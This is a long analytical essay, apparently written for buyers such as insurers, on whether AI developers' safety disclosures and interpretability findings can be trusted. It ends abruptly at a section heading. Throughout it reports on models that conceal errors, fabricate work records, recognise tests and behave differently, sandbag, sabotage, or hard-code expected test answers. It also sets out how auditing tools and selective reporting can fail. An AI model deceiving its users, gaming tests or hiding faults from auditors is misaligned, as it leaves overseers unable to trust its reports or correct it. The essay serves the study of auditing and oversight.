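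These numbers are invented, but the argument for Claim 3.4 depends on the same unknown. Checking it would require knowing how often Anthropic's white-box methods detect misalignment that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

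Later cards rely on the same argument. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, but says in the model's card that its overall assessment of misalignment risk remains low "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". This is reasonable if the models are alike, but a customer for Opus 5.5 is relying partly on an argument made mainly about earlier models.

More basically, Claim 3.4 addresses a different danger from the one the insurer faces. Anthropic is asking whether a model might help cause a catastrophe. An agent that invents a price comparison in a claims file poses no such threat, so Claim 3.4 could be correct and the agent still unfit for the job. The same difference explains why Anthropic does not consider the ten patterns in the Fable 5.1 card "indicators of significant misalignment concerns", even though they include making things up and leaving out important caveats, the faults that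 worry the insurer.

### Why admissions are easier to believe

Some of these findings make the models harder to sell, such as the finding that features for concealment were active while a model misbehaved. Others help sales, such as the verdict on the ten patterns or Anthropic's statement that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". Favorable statements often compare a model with its predecessors, so they reassure only customers who were satisfied with those predecessors.

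An admission is easier to believe because a developer has little reason to report a fault its model lacks. Anthropic, for example, would gain little by falsely reporting that Mythos 5 was aware of its transgressions, and might lose customers. The insurer can therefore usually assume that the developer believes what it admits, though the developer may still be mistaken about what the activations mean.

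American evidence law uses the same reasoning. Federal courts generally exclude statements made outside court, but they make an exception when the witness is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the damaging remarks themselves. The rest of a confession is not treated as more credible, because mixing falsehoods with damaging truths is an effective way to lie.

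A developer could likewise use admissions to gain trust for a larger claim. In the previous section's example of the insurer's scan, suppose that 40% of developers are candid and the other 60% report every failed scan as a pass. A model reported as passing then has a 15.5% chance of having a fault, slightly too high for the insurer to deploy it. Suppose also that candid developers publish a small embarrassing finding about 90% of their models, and the others about only 45%. A developer that publishes one has a 57% chance of being candid, and the chance of a fault in a model it reports as passing falls to 13.4%. That is low enough for the insurer to deploy the model, even though the embarrassing finding was not about the fault it fears.

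Less honest developers would soon see the advantage of publishing small admissions. Once they do so for more than 60% of their models, an admission no longer justifies deployment, and at 90% it gives firms no information. Only the prospect of losing customers deters them, so an admission that customers ignore is easy to imitate and is weak evidence for the developer's other claims.

Anthropic's admissions do the company some harm, but not enough to ruin it. IT之家 ran its article under a headline claiming that the company's agents attack their own kind and hide the traces of their violations, which is bad publicity. Anthropic also disclosed that it had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". On the other hand, the company sells itself partly on safety research, and detecting a model's misconduct demonstrates its skill. The misconduct it admits is often a model going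 too far in trying to help the user, which some customers may find easy to forgive.

At least one experienced reader, Mowshowitz, was at first sceptical of such reports but writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this one was moderately reassuring, because Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. That reassurance applies only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An insurer should attach the same condition, and Anthropic's disclosures can't show that it is met.

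### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and EU law

Developers differ in how much they publish. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's long ones. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro named some tests without giving their results. These are one commentator's opinions, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

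OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish interpretability research separately from their product documents. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, OpenAI researchers identified features in GPT-4o that affect whether it behaves badly after training on narrow sets of bad examples. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Anyone with enough computing power can use it to repeat an analysis, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with the findings on Mythos 5. But an insurer that deploys Gemini learns little about its agent from a result on Gemma.

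These differences also affect how a buyer should read a developer's admission of a problem in its model. A developer that looks inside its models and publishes what it finds will appear to have worse models than one that doesn't look. If insurers avoided the developer with the most alarming system card, they would give developers a reason to publish less.

The law could remove this penalty by requiring every developer to disclose the same things. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act partly does this. The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model can perform, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture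 and number of parameters, the permitted size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data.

Interpretability findings are not on that list. An insurer could argue that a model's known tendency to misreport its own work is a limitation that the developer must disclose. Even if that argument succeeded, the developer would have to describe the tendency but not necessarily supply the evidence for it, and the Act protects trade secrets. The developer also owes this duty only to the company that builds the AI system. If the insurer buys a finished claims agent from a software vendor, the documentation goes to the vendor.

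Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess serious risks to the public and document this work for the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet these duties, and Anthropic lists it among the regimes its compliance framework addresses. None of this entitles customers to see the underlying analysis.

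### Two audits of public claims

Two audits from 2026 measured how far readers can check developers' public claims in general. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. It scored the claims on six aspects of reproducibility and found 21% of them, or about 13, directly verifiable. Claims most often failed because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or readers had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

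The sample is small, at 61 claims. Even if they were drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share the same faults, which widens the range. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. The exact figure matters less here than the finding that most claims failed.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on the OECD's policy principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models.

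| Rating | All 412 claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The overall share of well-supported claims has a margin of error of about five percentage points. This share is higher than Chaudhury's 21%, but the two figures measure different things. A claim can be well supported even if readers don't have everything they need to verify it, and Mahule's sample includes reports by an outside evaluator as well as developers' documents.

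Safety claims fared worst in Mahule's audit, possibly because they are harder to check. When a developer reports a score on a named public benchmark, a reader can run the benchmark again. A statement that a model is safe or honest usually summarises many tests, some of them private, and is often a claim that something is absent. Interpretability findings have these problems, and checking them also requires access to the model's activations. By Chaudhury's standard, an outsider could not directly verify any of the findings about Claude's internals described above.

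Secrecy about weights is only part of the explanation. Anyone can download the weights of most models on Hugging Face, yet Mahule found most of the claims there and in the HELM reports less than well supported. Two of Chaudhury's three main causes of failure are ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures, which a developer could correct without revealing any secrets. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic could have published the number of flagged transcripts, the share that showed each pattern, the investigator's instructions and the meaning of the five ratings. The insurer still could not have repeated the analysis, but it would have known how often the model made things up in those transcripts, and an auditor with access to the weights would have had a specific figure to test.

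## Can a developer mislead by leaving things out?

A developer can mislead a buyer without saying anything false, by publishing only the findings that help a sale. Some economists have an optimistic theory that a seller who can prove good news will end up revealing bad news too, because buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing. If this held for AI developers, the insurer would only need to notice which findings a system card leaves out.

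### How silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples each box holds and can reveal as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later and hold him to the label. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

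Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more show their grades, the others average 2.9. An employer who sees no grades therefore assumes 2.9, and every student above that does better to show theirs. Once they do, the rest average 2.45, so those above that average want to show their grades too. The average then falls to about 2.2, and it keeps falling until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from showing their grades.

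The same thing could happen with the insurer's scan, which 820 of 1,000 models pass. Suppose every developer runs the scan and can show the result but not fake it. Developers whose models pass will show the result, so the insurer can infer that a model failed if its developer shows nothing. Of the 180 models that fail, 140 (78%) have a fault. The insurer learns as much as if the law required every developer to publish its result, although the law only has to stop developers from lying. Grossman's argument works even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, when the temptation to mislead is greatest.

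Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with many pieces of data who may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer is extremely sceptical about anything missing, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom points out that this only works if the buyer can check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman also assumes that explaining and checking a statement takes almost no effort, and contrasts this with a doctor who would need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his research on ulcers. Interpretability findings are also hard to explain and check, so they are more like the ulcer research than the apples.

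### Why the insurer can't read silence this way

The insurer often doesn't know whether a developer has run a particular analysis. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. Smith gives one answer, which is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. If half of the students in Smith's example had no grades to show, everyone with less than about 2.8 would keep quiet, and employers would treat every silent student as a 2.8 student, including someone with a 2.1.

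The effect on the insurer depends on how many developers run the scan. Suppose that only 10% of models are faulty. This is below the insurer's limit of 1/7, so it would deploy a model it knew nothing about. If every developer ran the scan and only those with a pass published the result, 115 models in 1,000 would have no published result. Of these, 70 would be faulty, so a model with no published result would have a 61% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that only 40% of developers run the scan and all of those with a pass publish it. The insurer sees no result for 646 models, of which 600 were never scanned and 46 failed. The chance of a fault in this group is 13.6%, slightly below the limit, so the insurer deploys all of them, including the 46 that failed.

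Developers can hide failures like this until about 44% of them run the scan. Above that share, the insurer should refuse any model without a result. Few developers publish white-box findings about their commercial models today, so buyers have little reason to react when a finding is missing. A developer may also prefer not to look for faults, because analysis takes time, and knowing about a fault can bring legal liability.

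A developer may also stay silent because disclosure is too burdensome. In Smith's example, if showing grades were as bad for a student as losing 0.3 points, everyone below 2.6 would stay silent, and the silent students would average 2.3. A developer that wants an outsider to rerun its scan has to pay its researchers to help, protect the weights and accept that rivals may learn something. If this cost $3 million, the developer would not do it to win an insurer worth $1 million a year, even if the model had passed. Secrecy also explains some of the redactions in published reviews of AI developers. A developer with a sound model can therefore stay silent, and the insurer would be wrong to treat its silence as an admission.

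Smith suggests a rough way to tell these explanations apart. The cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information. Dye's explanation fits better when disclosure would cost little and outsiders don't know whether managers have anything to disclose. Anthropic is known to examine its models' internals, so if it published nothing on a fault it had the tools to look for, the insurer could reasonably ask why. If a developer has never published such work on its products, the most likely explanation for its silence is that nobody looked for the fault.

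Unravelling also needs buyers who are suspicious of silence, and people often aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback.

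An invented version of such a game shows why trust prevents unravelling. Suppose the information is a whole number from 1 to 5, the receiver tries to guess it, and the sender earns more from a higher guess. If receivers guess 2.5 whenever the sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by staying silent, so the correct guess after silence is 1.5. If receivers learned to guess 1.5, senders with a 2 would start to disclose, and silence would soon mean 1.

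The insurer lacks feedback because it will seldom discover a concealed error. Insurers do, however, have more practice than most people at noticing omissions. If an applicant leaves the question about previous claims blank, an underwriter will probably ask about it. But an omission from a system card leaves no visible blank, because the developer chooses the headings. A reader has to think of the missing question before noticing that it is unanswered.

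A frank report on one subject may not make readers more careful about another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a laboratory experiment in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could report on two attributes instead of one. The senders expected receivers who saw only one attribute to grow suspicious about the other, but the receivers did not become more sceptical. If a model card has twenty candid pages on the model's ability to help hackers but no figure for concealed errors, an insurer should find the omission odder because of that candour.

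### One pass out of several scans

Besides publishing a single scan or keeping silent, a developer can run several scans and publish the best result. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an informed sender chose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. It compares the effects of selection (choosing which items to show) with those of concealment. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection was the greater problem.

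A developer can ruin good evidence by reporting only the scans that a model passes. In the insurer's example, as before, 20% of models are faulty, and each scan passes 95% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones. Suppose a developer runs *n* scans and reports a pass if it gets at least one. It then has a pass to report with probability 1 − 0.05ⁿ for a sound model and 1 − 0.7ⁿ for a faulty one. The first probability is already 0.95 after one scan, so further scans mostly raise the chance that a faulty model has a pass to report.

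| Scans run | Sound models with a pass, out of 800 | Faulty models with a pass, out of 200 | Chance of a fault behind a reported pass | Average gain per model offered, if the insurer deploys on a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 60 | 7.3% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 798 | 102 | 11.3% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 800 | 131 | 14.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 800 | 152 | 16.0% | −1.1 |
| 10 | 800 | 194 | 19.5% | −3.7 |

With three scans, the chance of a fault is just under the insurer's limit of 1/7 (14.3%), and deployment still earns a small profit. With four, the chance is over the limit. After ten, the reported pass is almost useless as evidence, because nearly every faulty model also gets at least one pass. The developer has told the truth in each case, and an auditor who reran the published scan would get the same pass.

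The calculation assumes that the scans are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model is faulty, its result on one scan doesn't help us predict its result on another. Real scans of one model would probably not be independent. Two probes trained on the same examples of deception, for instance, are likely to miss the same cases. If every scan always gave the same result, running ten would do no harm and the chance of a fault would stay at 7.3%. Real scans are likely somewhere between these two extremes, so a developer might need more than four attempts to make its report misleading. But each attempt takes little work. A researcher can fit a probe to a different layer, move the threshold or change the sample of sessions, and each change gives the model another chance to pass.

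A developer can mislead by leaving things out without intending to. Suppose a researcher tries three probes, two of them flag the model, and the researcher decides that those two must be badly trained and writes up only the third. That decision may be right. But if researchers look for mistakes mainly in the probes with unwelcome results, they will produce the same biased record as a developer that sets out to mislead.

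The three scans would be useful to an insurer that saw all of them. The chance of a fault would be 0.8% if the model passed all three, 26% if it passed two, and 94% if it passed one. In each case, the developer could write "the model passed our scan". An insurer that saw every result and deployed only after three passes would gain 6.5 units per model offered, compared with 0.1 if it saw only one pass chosen by the developer.

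The insurer's scepticism should depend on what it knows about the developer's choices. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the insurer knows that the developer ran three scans but had room to report only one, the right figure is 14.1%. If the developer could have reported all three, its silence about the other two suggests that they failed, and the figure is closer to 94%. An insurer that doesn't know there were three scans can't make either inference, so it calculates 7.3% from the one pass it sees.

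### When valid methods disagree

A developer can also choose between methods that give different answers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in software that explains automated decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. Post-hoc explanation methods estimate which facts about the applicant mattered most to a finished model's decision, or which change would have reversed it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where the party explaining the decision would prefer that nobody could contest it.

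Researchers applied four methods to one model's prediction for one person. One method gave a large role to the first of twelve facts about that person, while another gave the largest role to the ninth. In data on German borrowers, they found more than 100 different explanations for each person, each describing a difference that would have changed the decision. Researchers can rule out a method that ignores the model altogether, but there is no true explanation to compare the remaining methods against, so nobody can show that one of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

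Bordt and colleagues argue that if several defensible methods disagree, the bank can choose whichever explanation suits it. The applicant can produce a different explanation but can't prove that the bank's is wrong. The bank's explanation therefore can't settle the dispute, even if the bank applied its method perfectly. They say an examiner who wants to know whether the bank discriminates should ignore the explanations, design her own tests and put cases to the model directly.

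The argument applies to some interpretability findings better than others. Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of single decisions by fairly small models whose inputs are tables of facts. They did not study the reading of activations in language models. Researchers can also check the answers to some questions about an agent. A session log shows whether the agent opened the repair estimate, and if researchers have planted a fault in a copy of the model, they know what a good scan should find. It is harder to check whether an agent meant to deceive. In the calculator experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to decide what the references to deception meant. Another laboratory with different methods might have decided otherwise, and no log could show which was right.

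Their advice to test the model directly is also less useful to the insurer than to someone investigating a bank. An agent may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a loan model gives the same answer to the same application whether or not an examiner sent it. That risk is the reason to look inside the agent, so the insurer still needs interpretability findings. But it should be wary of findings that depend heavily on the developer's choice of method, because the developer has a product to sell.

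The insurer and its developer can also become adversaries. While they are setting up the claims agent, both want to find faults, so the developer has good reason to use its most revealing method. If the agent later conceals errors and the insurer asks for compensation, the developer will prefer the method that makes the model look confused or the insurer's instructions look unclear. The insurer would do well to agree on the method with the developer while they are still on good terms.

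### Registration, full reporting and fixed methods

One remedy for selective reporting is to settle the analysis before anyone knows the result. The developer would register a plan with an outsider, stating which scan it will run, on which version of the model and which sessions, at what threshold, and what would count as a failure. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason. The insurer then knows to expect a result and again has reason to be suspicious if none appears, so unravelling has a chance to work.

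Registration is harder to enforce for a scan than for a drug trial. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, because it needs patients and hospitals, but a developer can scan its own model overnight and then register only a plan it already knows will succeed. If it runs ten scans privately and registers one that passed, the chance of a fault is still 19.5%. The developer could instead register before training ends, when the final weights don't yet exist, although a late snapshot might give it a good idea of the result. An outsider could also choose the test sessions after registration, which would at least stop the developer from picking easy ones.

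A registered plan can also miss what nobody thought to look for. Anthropic found the ten patterns in its Fable 5.1 card without working from a fixed list of faults. A developer that ran only registered scans might never have noticed the invented test results. It makes more sense to let researchers explore freely and to mark which results come from a registered plan. The insurer can take a worrying exploratory finding seriously, but should be more cautious about relying on a reassuring one.

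A duty to report every result would deal with selection more directly, and the difference between gains of 0.1 and 6.5 units shows how much it could help. But "result" is hard to define. A researcher may try hundreds of small variations in a week, most of them broken or pointless. Few insurers would read a report on all of them, so they would rely on a summary, and the developer would choose what went into it. The duty might also discourage developers from running scans that could fail. A more practical rule would require the developer to state, for each kind of fault, how many scans it completed on the released model and how many the model passed. This would add almost nothing to the report's length, and in the insurer's case, reading "two of three" instead of "passed" would reverse the decision.

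The third remedy is for an industry body or regulator to require all developers to use the same method. This would stop a developer from choosing whichever method suits it and let the insurer compare developers. The developer would still have some discretion, because Bordt and colleagues found that even a single method's explanations depend on its settings, the data it uses for comparison and details of the model that barely affect its accuracy. In one of their examples, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the same method could explain them differently even where they agreed. A required method may also go out of date quickly, since the method for describing activations in plain English appeared only in 2026. A measure also loses value as evidence about a model if the developer used it to train that model.

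Without waiting for a regulator, the insurer can take the simpler step of sending the developer a questionnaire, as it does with people applying for a policy. It could ask how many analyses of concealment the developer has run on the served model, what each one found, and whether the list is complete, and it could make the signed answers part of the contract. A developer that left out a failed scan would then be making a false statement instead of just staying silent. This brings the insurer closer to the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom assumed, but only if someone could discover the lie, and the records of the missing scan would be on the developer's own computers.

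## What does access to a model's internals let an auditor find?

An auditor with access to the developer's computers could look for that missing scan and run new ones. Developers resist giving this access, so it matters how much more an auditor can find by reading a model's weights and activations than by sending it questions.

### What behavioural tests leave open

A model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and more behavioural testing would not expose it. Suppose, as before, that 200 of 1,000 models are faulty, and that a faulty model conceals an error in one claim out of 100. If it also does this in tests, a thousand carefully checked test claims will almost certainly expose it. But if three-quarters of the faulty models recognise tests and behave well in them, the tests expose only 50. The other 150 remain among 950 models with clean records, so the chance of a fault is 15.8%,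 still above the insurer's limit of 1/7 (14.3%), and another million test claims would not lower it. Tests alone can justify deployment only if fewer than two-thirds of faulty models recognise them, and the test results don't show how many do.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this argument. If a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, no finite set of tests can identify its hidden properties. The paper also describes a version of the open-weight model Llama 3 that matches a well-behaved model in standard black-box tests but behaves differently outside them. The proof covers only tests that the model can recognise, so more realistic tests would also help.

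Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests enough to show what a model can do and how biased or robust it is, but not enough to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

Governments increasingly ask developers for assurances of the harder kind. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments. For each, they recorded the access that its accepted evidence assumes and whether outsiders could verify the claims with the access they normally get. They use seven as their main cases:

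| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Can outsiders verify the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | No |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Some claims fully, others partly |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Partly |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behaviour and documents | Partly |
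| Council of Europe AI Convention | Behaviour | Partly |
| OECD Recommendation on AI (2019) | Behaviour | Partly |

"Partly" means that outsiders could verify more if developers gave them controlled access. California has the worst rating because outside evaluators would need access to the model's internals to check a developer's claims about catastrophic capabilities, and they do not routinely have it. The ratings involve judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments, including the first three in the table, against the legal text.

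Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices rely on it. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what they can do. They also concede that interpretability is "not yet mature enough" to close the gap on its own. The objection they take most seriously is that a probe's result could be repeatable and still miss the computation that matters. They would therefore ask for evidence about the same claim from a probe, from activation patching (in which researchers replace some of the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes), and from a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If such evidence is not reproducible, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims.

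*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons to examine a model's internals. An auditor with black-box access sees only the answers to questions that someone thought to ask, and a developer that knows the questions can adjust those answers without fixing the model. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If a filter blocks dishonest file notes during an audit, the insurer may learn nothing about what the model would write without the filter. White-box access also lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and retrain a copy of the model to bring out dormant behaviour. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data.

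*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a blog post by someone whose company does black-box audits, dismisses the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes one advantage, that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That advantage is weaker for an agent that may recognise when it is being tested.

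### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers can measure what access adds by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test, which they called an auditing game, with four teams. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and the teams had to discover their common cause. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

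Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team limited to the public interface failed. Because the successful teams had both, the game could not show how much each contributed, though the result is often cited as evidence for white-box access.

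Later experiments help to separate them. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reports that AI agents replaying the game won 13% of the time when working alone and 42% when an outer process pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning, but the data seems to have helped more. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, notes that anyone who can search the training data finds the fault in seconds with plain keywords. When Anthropic withheld the data, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations won 12 to 15% of the time, four to five times the rate of the comparison methods.

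The training data was so revealing because Marks and colleagues had planted the fault partly by training the model on documents that described the reward model's flaws. Such documents probably don't exist for the fault the insurer fears. If an agent invents price comparisons because tidy notes scored well in training, the data may contain thousands of well-scored notes and no record that some were untrue. An auditor would have to compare the notes with what the model had done, which takes far longer than a keyword search.

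Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Simple black-box methods almost never got the finished model to reveal it. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that became active where the model was exploiting the flaws, for example when it added a film recommendation to an unrelated answer or wrote needless decimal places. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not. An auditor who looked up where the feature was usually active might well have ignored it, because in the original Llama model it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms.

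### Fifty-six models with planted faults

The result of a single game may depend on the particular fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

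An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, which were all black-box. In each tool, a second model wrote many varied prompts, which might start the test model's answer for it or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. A deploying firm could try the same approach if the developer's service allows such prompts.

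White-box tools helped less, and only with some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

More information can distract an investigator and make it less successful. When one tool steered the test model towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued them. In other runs, the investigator had a good clue but did not understand it. One test model had a fault similar to the insurer's. Given an impossible programming problem, it wrote in the answers that the tests expected and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the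 investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the fault.

Access to internals also clearly helped in some cases. One test model criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. Two of the black-box tools still did better, succeeding in 15 runs each.

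These figures probably understate what a skilled auditor could do. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the company has since released much stronger ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think better investigators may get more out of the same tools. But they warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually throughout training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

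The success of the black-box tools may also depend on how readily the test models disclosed their planted behavior. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits succeeded more often on models that disclosed their planted bias more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. AuditBench fits this pattern, since its best black-box tools gained most on models trained on documents, which also disclosed their planted behavior more readily than the others.

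*Pando* (2026) tests the point by varying whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, some white-box methods did better, particularly those that calculate how much each part of the input affected the output, but most added little. The insurer worries that the claims agent's account of its work may be misleading, so these results support examining the claims agent's internals, provided the auditor picks a method that works.

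Human auditors also do much better when a model doesn't conceal what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, but not to conceal it, and did not accuse either of the two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had the harder task of finding models that deliberately performed below their ability, and they could not reliably tell these models from harmless ones. Probes were more informative than reading transcripts, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models with unusual habits.

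### How much access is enough?

Developers might be more willing to reveal part of a model than all of it. Goyal, Cen and Ho therefore measured how much each increase in access helps an auditor, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many examples it had and how large it was.

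More access to the model helped little on one task, estimating how differently the model treats two groups of people. It reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. The difference in treatment is calculated from two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

In a test by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor needed access to the model's internals to catch a developer giving false answers. The auditor sent a question, and the developer returned either the model's real answer or its answer to a different question. An auditing network gave each answer a suspicion score, and the researchers measured the probability that a false answer scored higher than a true one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the network saw only the answers,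 the probability stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many questions the auditor asked or how large the network was. With access to all the model's layers, it rose to about 0.69 on average.

This task bears on the fifth condition, that the model examined is the served model, because a developer could secretly direct an auditor's questions to a better-behaved model. The experiment used small classifiers that answer only yes or no, but a language model's reply contains much more information, so an auditor could notice some substitutions from the text. A developer could also falsify the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, since the false activations would have to be consistent across many layers, but the auditor would need a good enough method and enough samples to notice.

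For the remaining task, they tried to detect lies told by four open-weight language models, each with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Seeing one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and the one layer, the score was 0.98. A developer that refuses to share its weights could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by releasing the activations from a single layer. The results differed for one of the four models, Mistral's, where deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for the missing access.

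These good results were for lies of the type in the training examples, in which the researchers had instructed the model to deceive. On other types, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer than it normally would, the scores for two of the models were slightly below 0.5, about what guessing would achieve. More access sometimes lowered the score, and so did more training examples. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditing network was learning the details of one kind of lie instead of what lies have in common.

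A fall from 0.99 to 0.67 would matter a great deal to the insurer. Suppose that 500 of its half a million claims a year contain a concealed error, and that it sets the detector to flag 1% of honest claims, or about 5,000. If the suspicion scores for honest and dishonest claims follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 0.99 would catch about 416 of the 500. A detector at 0.67 would catch about 22, with the same 5,000 false alarms. An agent that misreports its own work without being told to lie is probably closer to the unfamiliar case, so an auditor who quotes the higher figure should say which kind of lies it applies to.

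### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

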